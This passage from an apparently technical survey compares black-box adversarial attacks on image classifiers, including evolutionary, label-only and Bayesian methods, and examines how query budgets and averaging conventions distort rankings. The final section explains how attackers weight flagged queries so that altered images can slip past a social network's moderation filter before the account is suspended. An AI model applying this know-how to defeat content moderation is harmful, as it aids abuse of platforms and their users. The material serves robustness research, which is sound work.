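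The size of the change also depends on how the attacker generates new candidates. When Su and colleagues reduced the scale factor in differential evolution from 0.5 to 0.1, the average change on the all-convolutional network fell from 24.6 levels to 20.4, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 72.29% to 71.86%.

POBA-GA ignores size until a candidate succeeds. For an untargeted attack with margin M, measured in probabilities, the fitness is

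$$\phi = \begin{cases} M & \text{if the candidate fails}, \\ M - 3\,Z/Z_{\max} & \text{if it succeeds}. \end{cases}$$

A higher score is better. Z measures the size of the change, and Z_max is the largest Z in the generation that produced the first misclassification. The attacker can therefore focus on crossing the decision boundary first and reduce the size of the change later.

However, the penalty starts abruptly. A candidate of size Z_max loses 3 points as soon as it succeeds, and since M is never above 1, its fitness is then at most −2, lower than any failure can score. Even a very confident success ranks below a near miss unless its change is smaller than about a third of Z_max. Chen and colleagues still report success rates of 95% to 100%. Their initial noise varies widely in strength, which may produce successes with small changes often enough, or their code may differ from the formula.

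The printed rule for choosing parents has a similar problem. It sets each candidate's chance of selection to its fitness divided by the sum of all the fitnesses. Before the first success every fitness is negative, so the worst candidate is the most likely to be chosen, as in GenAttack's printed crossover formula. The best candidates still survive, because parents and children compete together for places in the next generation.

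Williams and Li avoid these trade-offs by comparing candidates in a fixed order:

1. A success beats a failure.
2. Of two successes, the one with the shorter change (in Euclidean length) wins.
3. Of two failures, the one with the lower loss wins.

They describe this as minimising the loss first and the length second, but the loss stops mattering once both candidates succeed.

The three rules can give different results for the same pair. In the example below, all three use C as the measure of size, and the largest change in the generation of the first success had C = 1.

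| Candidate | True class | Strongest wrong class | C | Weighted sum (lower wins) | POBA-GA (higher wins) | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.200 | −0.10 | no |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.275 | −0.50 | yes |

The weighted sum and POBA-GA both rank A, which failed, above B, while Williams and Li's rule ranks B higher. If the largest change had been three times as big, B's POBA-GA fitness would have been 0.10, and POBA-GA would also have ranked B higher.

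The success-first rule is safer for an attacker who might run out of queries, because a failure can never displace a success. But it ignores the size of the margin when comparing two successes, so one with a margin of 0.001 ranks above one with a margin of 0.60 if its change is slightly smaller. The search therefore tends to end right at the boundary, where a little noise or compression may restore the true label. POBA-GA keeps a larger margin, which stayed at about 0.9 on average with a penalty weight of 3.

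The second ranking criterion can vary with the attack's goal. *MoCo-EA* (2026) also ranks successes above failures, but its second criterion is a lower true-class probability. This suits its attack, which has a fixed perturbation limit and doesn't need to find the smallest change.

In Williams and Li's tests of untargeted attacks on MobileNet, an ImageNet network, their rule and the equal-standing rule both succeeded on about 98.2% of images, but the average length of the change was 40.5 with their rule and 68.5 with the equal-standing rule. Under equal standing, a shorter successful change doesn't beat a longer one with lower loss, so long changes can survive. The single-candidate attack with the success-first rule averaged 60.1, although it also made its variations somewhat differently.

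### When the classifier returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels could try to estimate the missing scores. Chen and colleagues did this by querying 100 noisy copies of each candidate and using the share of copies given each label as that label's probability. On VGG19, the success rate fell from 98% to 73%, and the first success took 6,276 queries instead of 536. At 100 queries per candidate, 6,276 queries cover only about 63 candidates, little more than one generation of 50. If the count is right, typical successes took little search beyond the starting noise.

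Most label-only attacks don't estimate scores. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) explains that they usually start from an image that already meets the attacker's goal and then shrink its difference from the original. *RLGPA* (2026) describes a simple example, Pointwise, which greedily restores original values as long as the image keeps its wrong label. SparseEvo, a related population-based attack, evolves the choice of which pixels to alter.

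The usual fitness, which the attacker minimises, is

$$F(x') = \lVert x' - x \rVert + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x' \text{ succeeds}, \\ m & \text{if it fails}, \end{cases}$$

where m is a very large number or infinity. This is Williams and Li's rule without its last step, because the attacker has no loss with which to compare two failures.

Labels affect the ranking only if some candidates succeed and others fail. Suppose m is 1,000 and three candidates lie at distances of 10, 12 and 15 from the original.

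| Distance | Fitness if all fail | Fitness if all succeed | Fitness if only the nearest fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 12 | 1,012 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 1,015 | 15 | 15 |

If all three fail or all three succeed, the order is the same, and the attacker could have computed it from the distances without any queries. This does little harm when all succeed, since the attacker wants to move closer to the original anyway. When all fail, the same ranking moves the search back towards the original and away from any misclassification. With an infinite penalty, the failures all tie, so selection has no basis for choosing among them.

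An attacker can get informative labels by comparing candidates at the same size. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses this to choose a direction in which to alter the image. The attacker applies all the directions at one fixed size and compares the labels, instead of searching for the exact boundary along each direction. If several directions are still tied after a set number of rounds, the attacker picks one of them at random.

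### Starting from an image of the target class

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) uses the infinite penalty with a single candidate. Its method is a version of the (1+1)-CMA-ES, which adds covariance adaptation to the (1+1) strategy. The child replaces the parent only if it still passes the success test and lies closer to the original.

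Dong and colleagues start the search from an image that already passes the success test. A search that started from a failure would probably never find a success, since adding random noise to an image rarely changes its label. In an untargeted attack, they start from random noise, which the system doesn't recognise as the right person. In a targeted attack, they start from a photograph of the person they want to impersonate. The attacker then makes that photograph look more and more like the original face while keeping the target label.

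Purely random steps almost never bring the image closer. In a space with many dimensions, a random step is nearly at right angles to the line back to the original. If the candidate is at distance d and the step has length 0.1d, the new distance is

$$\sqrt{d^2 + (0.1d)^2} \approx 1.005\,d,$$

so the attacker rejects the child whatever its label. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of an acceptable step falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of values. With their noise level and equal spread in every direction, the bound for a 112 by 112 colour image is about one step in 35,000.

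They solve this by pulling each child a fraction μ of the way towards the original. With μ = 0.05, the same random step leaves the child at a distance of about 0.955d. A stronger pull makes faster progress but more often restores the correct label. Dong and colleagues balance the two by applying the one-fifth rule to μ instead of the noise.

In an impersonation test against the face-verification system ArcFace, using a public set of face photographs, the attack's mean squared change after 5,000 queries was 0.00012, compared with 0.0070 for the best competing attack. After 100,000 queries the gap had nearly closed (0.000012 against 0.000017). The method is therefore most useful to an attacker with a small or moderate query budget.

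Adapting the distribution alone accounted for little of this. In untargeted attacks on another system, SphereFace, it reduced the error at 10,000 queries from 0.00026 to 0.00024. The error fell further, to 0.00017, when Dong and colleagues varied only a few values at a time and favoured those that had helped before.

When the systems had to pick one of 500 identities, the mean squared change after 5,000 queries was only 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for impersonation as for an untargeted attack. This is consistent with the much larger gaps between targeted and untargeted score-based attacks, because every search here starts from an input that already succeeds, and the harder goal results in a larger remaining change.

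### DACES: querying only part of the population

When an attacker sees only labels, querying a larger population seems wasteful, since most labels just confirm what the candidates' distances suggest. Duwe, Münz and Hoos address this in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* by leaving many candidates unqueried. Their attack, DACES, uses CMA-ES with 23 candidates in its main version. They present it as the first study of ordinary CMA-ES in this setting, though the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists another label-only attack, EvoIBA, that applies CMA-ES near the boundary.

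DACES starts from the original image rather than from one far away. The attacker centres the candidates on the original and makes the noise about 1.5 times as strong in each generation until errors appear. The centre stays fixed meanwhile, so the misleading ranking of failed candidates can't move it. The attacker wastes queries or never reaches an error if the noise grows too slowly, but the first error may be much further from the original than necessary if it grows too fast.

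Duwe and colleagues write that a single error among the 23 candidates ends the widening. But their printed rule continues the widening as long as at least 95% of candidates have the correct label. With one error, 22 of 23 (95.7%) are still correct, so under that rule it takes two errors to end the widening.

Once the widening ends, the attacker ranks the candidates by distance, which takes no queries, and then decides how many labels to check.

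1. At first, the attacker queries only the candidate nearest the original. If it succeeds, the attacker treats all the others as successes too.
2. Once the nearest candidate has failed, the attacker queries the six nearest, which would carry well over four fifths of the weight in the next update if they all succeeded. The attacker penalises any failures among them and treats the other 17 as successes.
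3. When at least 75% of those six fail, which in practice means five, the attacker queries all 23.

The attacker can return from querying everyone to querying six, but never to querying just one.

This saves queries by assuming that the network misclassifies every unqueried candidate. The assumption is reasonable far from the boundary, where a whole cluster of heavily altered images is likely to have the wrong label. It can fail near the boundary, where a candidate may be further from the original without being further into another class's region, because it moved in a direction that hardly affects the label.

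The mistake can then influence the search directly. If four of the six nearest candidates fail, the penalty sends them to the bottom of the ranking, and unqueried candidates take their places. With the usual CMA-ES weights, the two confirmed successes carry about 44% of the weight in the next update, and the unqueried candidates, whose labels are unchecked, carry the rest. Yet the rule doesn't require a full check until a fifth candidate fails.

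Duwe and colleagues nevertheless report that selective querying allowed 80% more generations for the same budget in a version with 21 candidates. In that version, 30,000 queries would cover 1,428 full generations, but selective querying raised the average to 2,575. Most of the savings came from checking the nearest group, which the attacker did in 61.6% of generations. Checking only the nearest candidate accounted for 0.6%, although that stage lasted for thousands of generations on a few images.

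Not querying every candidate leaves room for more generations, and this benefit seems to outweigh the risk that unchecked labels will misdirect the search. In a comparison on four ImageNet networks, the version that queried every candidate did worse at nearly all budgets, though the comparison used only one random seed.

### The DACES trial

Duwe and colleagues tested seven ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained, and four networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each network, they ran untargeted attacks on 200 correctly classified images, with 30,000 queries per image. They repeated the DACES attacks ten times with different random seeds.

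They scored each attack by the area under the curve of distance against queries:

$$A = \sum_i q_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2.$$

Here δ_i is the change at step i, and q_i must be the number of queries spent on that step for the reported values to make sense. A lower area is better. Dividing the area by 30,000 gives the average size of the change over the attack, which is about 4.9 for DACES on ImageNet. An attack can therefore lower its area by shrinking the change early, even if it makes little progress later.

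Three of the competing attacks use the geometry of the boundary. HopSkipJump estimates which way the boundary faces from the labels of nearby samples, CGBA searches along a semicircular path, and Triangle Attack uses the angles of a triangle. The fourth is the (1+1)-CMA-ES of Dong and colleagues. The table gives areas in thousands.

| Attack | ImageNet average | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, ViT |
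|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 146.3 | 40.8 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 20.2 | 101.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 186.1 | 36.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 127.1 |
| CGBA | 303.5 | 32.0 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 24.1 | 52.1 |
| Triangle Attack | 257.2 | 85.3 | 67.0 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 156.5 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 255.2 | 90.8 | 17.7 | 18.0 | 19.7 | 307.9 |

DACES had the best average on ImageNet and the lowest area on four of the seven networks. CGBA had the lowest area on the other three but did so badly on the ResNets that its average was the worst. The best attack also depended on the query budget. On the two ordinary ResNets, Triangle Attack had the smallest changes up to about 3,000 queries, and DACES led after that.

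On CIFAR-100, DACES came third. Duwe and colleagues name HopSkipJump as the best attack there, but CGBA has the lower average. HopSkipJump won easily on the three convolutional networks but fell behind CGBA overall because of the results on ViT, a transformer.

The (1+1)-CMA-ES also had a lower area than DACES on those three convolutional networks because it shrank its changes sooner. By the end of the 30,000 queries, however, DACES had slightly smaller median changes on these networks (0.12 to 0.14, against 0.13 to 0.15). The (1+1)-CMA-ES has the worst average area in the table because ViT alone contributes about 85% of its total.

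The area also overstates DACES's lead over the (1+1) attack on ImageNet for anyone who plans to use the whole budget. The (1+1) attack's area is 74% larger than DACES's, mainly because the attack starts from random noise, far from the original image. After 30,000 queries, its median change, averaged over the seven networks, was only about 11% larger than DACES's (1.76 against 1.58).

Tuning may account for some of the remaining difference. Duwe and colleagues used an automatic search to choose DACES settings that minimised this same area, but ran the competing attacks with their published settings. For CIFAR-100, they reused the ImageNet settings and changed only the step size, so DACES might do better on CIFAR-100 if it were tuned for that dataset.

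## Query budgets: counting, stopping and comparing

The query budget, the number of queries an attacker may make, often affects which attack looks best, as in the DACES trial. It determines how many generations a population attack can run, which images count as failures and, in many papers, how much each failure adds to the average.

### From queries to generations

An attacker with N candidates makes N queries to score the first population and N more for each generation of children. After G generations of children, the total is

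$$Q = N + NG.$$

If the attacker stores each parent's score instead of querying the parent again, the one-pixel attack, with 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, can use 40,400 queries. Su and colleagues multiply the population size by the number of generations, which gives 40,000 and leaves out the first population. The averages they report for four networks, from 12,400 to 25,600, are all exact multiples of 400, so they probably also rounded to whole generations. Leaving out 400 queries hardly matters in a search of 40,000, but many later attacks need fewer than 400 in total.

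If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, an attacker using elitism already knows the best candidate's score. Each later generation then needs only N − 1 queries, so the total falls to N + (N − 1)G. The GenAttack algorithm, as Alzantot and colleagues published it, scores the elite again in every generation, which helps only when the scores are noisy. With their population of six and a budget of 100,000 queries, storing the elite's score would allow 19,998 generations of children instead of 16,665. With QuEry Attack's population of 70, the gain would be only about 1.4%.

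Some attacks don't query every candidate at every step. In consensus-based optimisation (CBO), Roith and colleagues query 10 of the 50 candidates at each step, so 10,000 queries allow about 1,000 steps instead of 200. DACES also leaves many candidates unqueried.

The count also depends on when the attacker checks for success. An attacker who checks each answer as it arrives can stop at the first adversarial example, while one who waits for the whole generation may make up to N − 1 more queries, or about half that on average if the first success is equally likely to come anywhere in the generation. The maximum is 399 extra queries for the one-pixel attack and five for GenAttack. Sending each generation as one batch saves time but uses these extra queries regardless of when the attacker checks the answers.

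Counting queries in batches can distort comparisons on images that are easy to attack. In one experiment, Roith and colleagues gave every candidate the same pattern of vertical stripes and searched for squares to add to it. On VGG-16, the median successful attack took one query with NES and ten with CBO. The stripes alone apparently fooled the network on many images. NES tests its starting image by itself, whereas CBO seems to count a full batch of ten, so the tenfold difference is probably a poor measure of how well either method searches.

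### When to stop

An attacker who stops at the first success also needs a rule for when to give up. The simplest is to use the whole budget, which allows every image the same number of queries but uses the most on images that may be impossible to attack. A fitness threshold can end the search too early or too late, as the one-pixel attack's thresholds do.

Stagnation rules are meant to end a hopeless search before the budget runs out. AdversarialPSO ends an untargeted attack after 20 generations without improvement. Suppose a search that is still making progress has a 10% chance of improving its best score in each generation. It will then fail to improve for 20 generations in a row about 12% of the time. If the chance of improvement falls to 3%, as it may late in a search, this happens 54% of the time. Waiting for 100 generations reduces that to about 5%, but uses 600 queries with six candidates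 per generation.

GenAttack waits for 100 generations and then continues with smaller changes. In the ImageNet experiments, Alzantot and colleagues set the mutation probability ρ and the mutation range α, a fraction of the perturbation limit, by

$$\rho = \max(0.1,\; 0.5 \times 0.9^k), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\; 0.4 \times 0.9^k),$$

where k is the number of times that the elite's fitness has failed to improve for 100 consecutive generations. Each of these plateaus reduces both settings by a tenth until they reach their minimums. At first, a mutation changes about half of the 27,648 values in the coarse perturbation, each by up to 0.02. With both settings at their minimums, it changes about 2,800 values by up to 0.0075.

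The rule adapts the search instead of ending it because a candidate that has stopped improving may still succeed. Large random changes can produce quick gains early on, but later they disturb values that already help. Smaller changes leave most of a good candidate intact, so a child has a better chance of being slightly fitter. Elitism preserves the best candidate, so continuing can only waste queries. Stopping would make some slow attacks fail that would otherwise have succeeded, which makes little sense with a budget of a million queries. In tests by Alzantot and colleagues, attacks with a decaying mutation rate needed fewer queries than those with fixed rates.

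This rule would have much less effect with a small budget. The mutation probability reaches its minimum after 16 plateaus, which take at least 1,600 generations, or 9,600 queries if the attacker scores all six candidates each time. A budget of 2,000 queries allows at most three plateaus, so the mutation probability could fall only from 0.50 to 0.36. An attacker with so few queries would need to wait fewer generations before each reduction or start with smaller mutations.

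*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses predicted progress instead of past failures to decide when to change tactics. The attack is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all earlier answers. The attacker makes five queries chosen to reveal the local slope, then repeatedly moves a single image in the direction with the largest expected improvement, given that the move improves the score. After 30 steps, or when that expected improvement falls below 0.005, the attacker measures the slope again.

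The expected improvement depends on both the model's average estimate of the slope and the uncertainty in that estimate. If the average estimate in some direction is zero, with standard deviation s, the expected improvement is still about 0.8s. The threshold therefore ends the moves only when the estimated slope is close to zero and its standard deviation is small.

### One long run or several short ones

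An attacker can also abandon a search and start again from a new random point. If a run of q queries has probability p of fooling the classifier on a particular image, then m independent runs succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

If a run of 20,000 queries succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of 50 independent runs will succeed 92% of the time. A single run of a million queries is better only if its chance of success exceeds 92%. Restarts help when runs succeed quickly from a lucky starting point and otherwise get stuck. One long run is better when every search progresses slowly. For example, if success always takes at least 30,000 queries, all 50 runs of 20,000 will fail.

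The success probability p has to refer to one image. A 5% success rate over a set of images might mean that the attack always succeeds on one image in twenty and never on the others, in which case restarts achieve nothing. It could also mean that each run has a 5% chance of succeeding on any image. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires running the attack several times on each image.

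Roith and colleagues tested CBO on an MNIST classifier trained to resist attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They allowed a million queries per image, divided among five runs of between 10,000 and 400,000 queries. They had noticed that CBO often succeeded when it ran longer, which is a reason to include some long runs. The classifier still labelled 88.53% of images correctly. Roith and colleagues compare this with an earlier result for Square Attack, which used the same total in 50 runs of 20,000 queries and left 88.25% correct.

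The two attacks make different kinds of changes, so the small gap between them can't show which way of dividing the budget is better. Testing this would require running the same attack with one long search and with many short ones. Both attacks did better than a standard attack with access to the gradients, which left the classifier with 89.62% accuracy.

Such a test is a reasonable way to measure a classifier's robustness, but few attackers could make that many queries. If Square Attack used its full million queries on every image that stayed correctly classified, it averaged about 7.5 million queries for each image the classifier got wrong. Running the short searches first would at least avoid starting a long one on an image that is easy to attack.

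### Two averages that can disagree

Papers disagree about what to do with failures when they report an average number of queries. Some average only the successful attacks, while others include every image and charge each failure the full budget. If a fraction u of the attacks fail, the averages are related by

$$\text{mean over all images} = (1-u) \times \text{mean over successes} + u \times \text{budget}.$$

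Roith and colleagues report the average number of queries both for successful attacks and for all images. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries, CBO failed on 1.5% of images and took 416.7 queries on average when it succeeded. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives an average over all images of 0.985 × 416.7 + 0.015 × 10,000, or about 560.5, which matches the figure they report. Including the failures raises the average by more than a third.

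Reporting both averages also lets readers check the failure rate. For CBO on VGG-16, the averages are 139.6 and 143.6, which implies that about 0.04% of attacks failed, but the paper reports 0.01%. The NES figures for Inception-v3 are also slightly inconsistent, since the formula gives about 1,526 and the paper reports 1,509.5.

The two conventions can reverse a ranking. Suppose three attacks each face eight easy images and two hard ones.

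| Attack | Queries per easy image | Queries per hard image | Mean over successes, budget 10,000 | Mean over all, budget 10,000 | Mean over all, budget 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | never succeeds | 100 | 2,080 | 480 |
| B | 100 | 3,000 | 680 | 680 | 480 |
| C | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

B does as well as A on every easy image and also fools the classifier on the hard ones. But averaged over successful attacks, B appears to need nearly seven times as many queries as A, because A's average excludes its failures.

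Counting the full budget for each failure corrects that, but the ranking then depends on the budget. C has a worse average than A with a budget of 2,000 queries, an equal one at 4,100 and a better one at 10,000. An attacker who gives up on a hard image has still used those queries, so the count is fair for someone with that budget, but it is less informative for someone with a different one.

In published results too, the ranking of two attacks can reverse depending on which images are averaged. Roith and colleagues tested a (1+1) strategy with Cauchy noise in one-pixel attacks on Inception-v3. It succeeded on 4.3% of images, compared with 7.5% for CBO. Its successful attacks took 31.8 queries on average, against 1,131.2 for CBO, but over all images the averages were 9,571.4 for the (1+1) strategy and 9,325.0 for CBO. Averaging only successes makes the (1+1) strategy look about 36 times as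 efficient, although it found far fewer adversarial examples. The averages over all images mainly reflect that both attacks usually fail.

CBO benefits from the same effect when its perturbations consist of smooth wave patterns. On Inception-v3, its successful attacks took about a third as many queries as NES's, but it succeeded far less often. Over all images, CBO averaged 8,242.8 queries and NES 5,443.1. Roith and colleagues print the lowest success-only average in bold, but they advise using the average over all images when success rates differ this much.

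In their main results, Gupta and colleagues count each failed attack as using the full query limit. They reran their stroke-based attack, STROKE, and the evolutionary patch attack IMPACT on ResNet-50 under the same conditions. STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of 796 queries, and IMPACT on 95.8% with an average of 839. Counting only successful attacks reverses the order, with averages of about 646 queries for STROKE and 437 for IMPACT. The figures that Gupta and colleagues copied from IMPACT's original paper give an average of about 710 queries per success. With those figures, STROKE would have the lower average whether or not failures were counted.

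The copied figures for Patch-RS, a single-candidate attack, have the same problem. On ViT-B/16, with a patch covering 2% of the image and a limit of 10,000 queries, the original figures are 91.8% success and an average of 1,524 queries. When Gupta and colleagues ran the published code, they got 94.28% and 2,915. They describe their reruns as broadly consistent with earlier results, but here the average nearly doubled even though fewer attacks failed. Differences between implementations or test images can therefore matter more than differences between attacks.

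A median that includes failures doesn't depend on how many queries the failures used, provided the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. But it ignores the hard images, so A and B in the example both have a median of 100. The fairest single comparison of query counts may be an average over the images that both attacks fooled, reported with the success rates. A and B would then tie at 100 queries, and the success rates would show that B fools more images.

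### Success as a function of the budget

A curve avoids having to choose one average or one budget. Let S(q) be the fraction of images on which the attack succeeds within q queries. The average over all images, with each failure charged the full budget Q, is

$$\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1} \left(1 - S(q)\right),$$

since every image that has not yet succeeded takes one more query. This is the area above the curve. For attack A, it is 100 queries during which no attack has succeeded, plus 9,900 during which a fifth of the images remain, or 100 + 1,980 = 2,080.

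The curve also shows that the ranking changes at 900 queries. A reaches 80% success after 100 queries and stays there, while C jumps from 0% to 100% after 900. A is therefore the better choice for an attacker with fewer than 900 queries per image, and C is better for one with more if success is all that matters.

Whether a larger budget is worthwhile depends on how many queries each additional success takes. When Gupta and colleagues raised STROKE's query limit from 5,000 to 10,000 in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, success rose from 96.8% to 98.4% and the average over all images rose from 700 queries to 796. If both results come from the same runs, the additional successes took 6,000 queries each, compared with about 720 per success under the lower limit. An attacker with many images to choose from would do better to give up on an image after 5,000 queries and try another.

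The same calculation gives a different result for targeted attacks. Raising the limit increased the success rate from 27.2% to 43.0% and the average query count from 4,335 to 7,544. Each additional success took about 20,300 queries, only about a quarter more than the 15,900 per success under the lower limit. Stopping at 5,000 queries would save little per success and lose more than a third of the successes.

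One curve can show results for several budgets only if the attacker would search the same way under each. Some attacks make smaller changes as the search goes on. If the total budget determines how quickly the changes shrink, an attack tuned for 2,000 queries can do better than the first 2,000 queries of a 10,000-query attack, so the curve understates what is possible with a smaller budget.

A curve is also less reliable when it is based on few images. Suwandi and Yin use 50 images per dataset. At a true success rate of 90%, random sampling gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference. On CIFAR-10, their curves also end at 2,000 queries, although each attack had a budget of 4,000.

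### The budgets in use

The largest query budgets per image in several studies differ by a factor of up to 500.

| Study | Year | Attack | Query budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 2017 | one pixel, untargeted, ImageNet | 40,400 |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 2018 | targeted, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100,000 |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 2018 | targeted, ImageNet | 1,000,000 |
| Lapid and colleagues | 2022 | untargeted, ImageNet | 84,000 |
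| Roith and colleagues | 2026 | untargeted, ImageNet | 10,000 |
| Roith and colleagues | 2026 | targeted, ImageNet | 100,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2026 | both goals, ImageNet | 5,000 or 10,000 |
| Fu and colleagues | 2026 | untargeted, ImageNet | 2,500 |
| Suwandi and Yin | 2026 | untargeted, MNIST | 2,000 |
| Suwandi and Yin | 2026 | untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 |

Query budgets have become smaller, but part of the apparent fall comes from comparing targeted attacks with untargeted ones. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, the budget fell from a million queries to 100,000 or fewer.

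A large query budget can dominate an average that includes failed attacks. GenAttack failed on 3.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. Counting each failure as the full budget of 100,000 queries would add 3,500 to its average, although the median successful attack took 804. With a budget of 10,000 and the same failure rate, the failures would add 350.

A small budget isn't evidence of a stronger attack. GRAPE averaged 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, less than a third of what its closest rival needed, but Suwandi and Yin compared it only with random search and other Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10, GRAPE attacked a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack on the same type of network with a limit less than a sixth as large, and it needed 147 queries on average. The individual networks and images differed, but the result suggests that GRAPE's lead wouldn't extend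 to the best random searches.

Suwandi and Yin say that they count a failed attack as using the full budget, but their result for random search on MNIST doesn't fit this. With a budget of 2,000, they report a mean of 1,971 queries and a standard deviation of 498. If no count can exceed 2,000, ten runs with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most about 92. Either they didn't apply the limit to random search or one of the numbers is wrong. The table gives no failure rates, which would help settle the question.

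The unit can also differ. Gupta and colleagues count rounds of candidate evaluation. Each round tests one new candidate for every image still under attack, so it normally means one query per image. In the printed algorithm, however, an image whose attack has just succeeded keeps receiving candidates until the current set of 25 is complete. The reported count ends at the success, so it may leave out up to 24 queries. A later candidate could also replace the successful image with one that has a lower true-class probability but fails.

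Attacking images together also loosens the limit on the size of the change to each image. STROKE stops adding strokes when the average covered area reaches the nominal limit, such as 2%. That average includes images on which the attack succeeded after a few strokes. If half the images finish with 0.5% of their area covered, the others can reach 3.5% before the average reaches 2%. Patch-RS keeps each patch within its limit, so comparing the two methods at equal query budgets still allows STROKE to change a larger area of the harder images.

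### What a query costs outside the laboratory

Laboratory budgets count every query equally and leave out the time needed to choose the next one. In the matched test on ResNet-50, IMPACT took 22.53 seconds per image and STROKE took 0.22, although their average query counts were within about 5% of each other. A remote service that took ten milliseconds per query would add about eight seconds to both, and IMPACT would still take nearly four times as long. At one second per query, the difference would hardly matter.

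This problem is worse for Bayesian methods. The time GRAPE needs to fit its model grows with the cube of the number of stored answers, so doubling the number of queries makes each fit take about eight times as long. This may be one reason Suwandi and Yin chose small budgets.

Prices and rate limits determine how much money and time a query budget requires. Ilyas and colleagues (2018) cited an image filter priced at 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries. At that price, a 10,000-query attack costs 24 dollars and a million-query attack costs 2,400. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) cites a limit of 2,400 posts per account per day on the social network X. If each post carries one image and counts as one query, 10,000 queries from one account take more than four days and a million take more than a year. The attacker also learns only whether the platform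 flags the post, which rules out attacks that need scores.

Detection can end an attack long before the query budget runs out. Salmani and colleagues estimate that X suspends an account after about five to ten posts that break its rules. In typical label-only attacks, about half the queries still get the original label. If that label is the forbidden one, an attacker who is allowed ten violations loses the account after about 20 queries. Attacks that start from the unaltered image lose it sooner, because nearly every query before the first success is a violation. The one-pixel attack, for example, has 400 candidates in its first population alone.

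Salmani and colleagues therefore replace the number of queries with a total cost:

$$\text{total cost} = c^* N_{\text{original}} + N_{\text{other}}.$$

N_original is the number of queries that still get the original label, N_other is the number of other queries, and c* is the weight of an original-label query relative to any other. Ordinary attacks weight all queries equally, so c* is 1. Earlier "stealthy" attacks were designed only to avoid original-label (flagged) queries, as if c* were infinite. One of them made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones.

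That is a poor trade under the platform's limits. Salmani and colleagues assume that the attacker needs a new account after ten violations or 2,400 posts. The 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts, while the million unflagged ones use up about 400. One flagged query therefore uses up as much of an account as 240 ordinary ones, so c* is 240. An attacker willing to wait for the next day's allowance would have a higher c*, since waiting replaces the ordinary posts but not a suspended account.

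Salmani and colleagues use c* to change how the attacker searches for the boundary between a flagged image and an unflagged one. Binary search tests the midpoint, which is equally likely to fall on either side of the boundary. Their method tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the unflagged image to the flagged one. With c* = 9, that is a tenth of the way, so the chance of a flagged result falls from a half to a tenth. An unflagged result then rules out only a tenth of the interval, so the search takes more queries, but its total is lower when each flagged query counts as c* unflagged ones. With c* = 1,000, the total for binary search is about 2.5 times as high.

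A similar change applies when the attacker estimates the direction of the boundary from noisy copies of an image. Moving the centre of the copies away from the original image reduces the number of answers that use up more of the query budget than others, and the attacker gives those answers more weight to compensate. Together, the two changes improve on existing attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

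Differences in cost between queries matter less in comparisons of untargeted score-based attacks that test each answer and stop at the first success. Every query before the last gets the original label, so if such a query costs c* and any other query costs 1, an attack that takes T queries costs (T − 1)c* + 1. The attack with fewer queries therefore still has the lower total cost. Label-only attacks that continue after the first success get a varying mixture of labels, so two attacks with the same number of queries can have very different costs. Ranking them by a curve of success or distance against queries may then give the wrong order.
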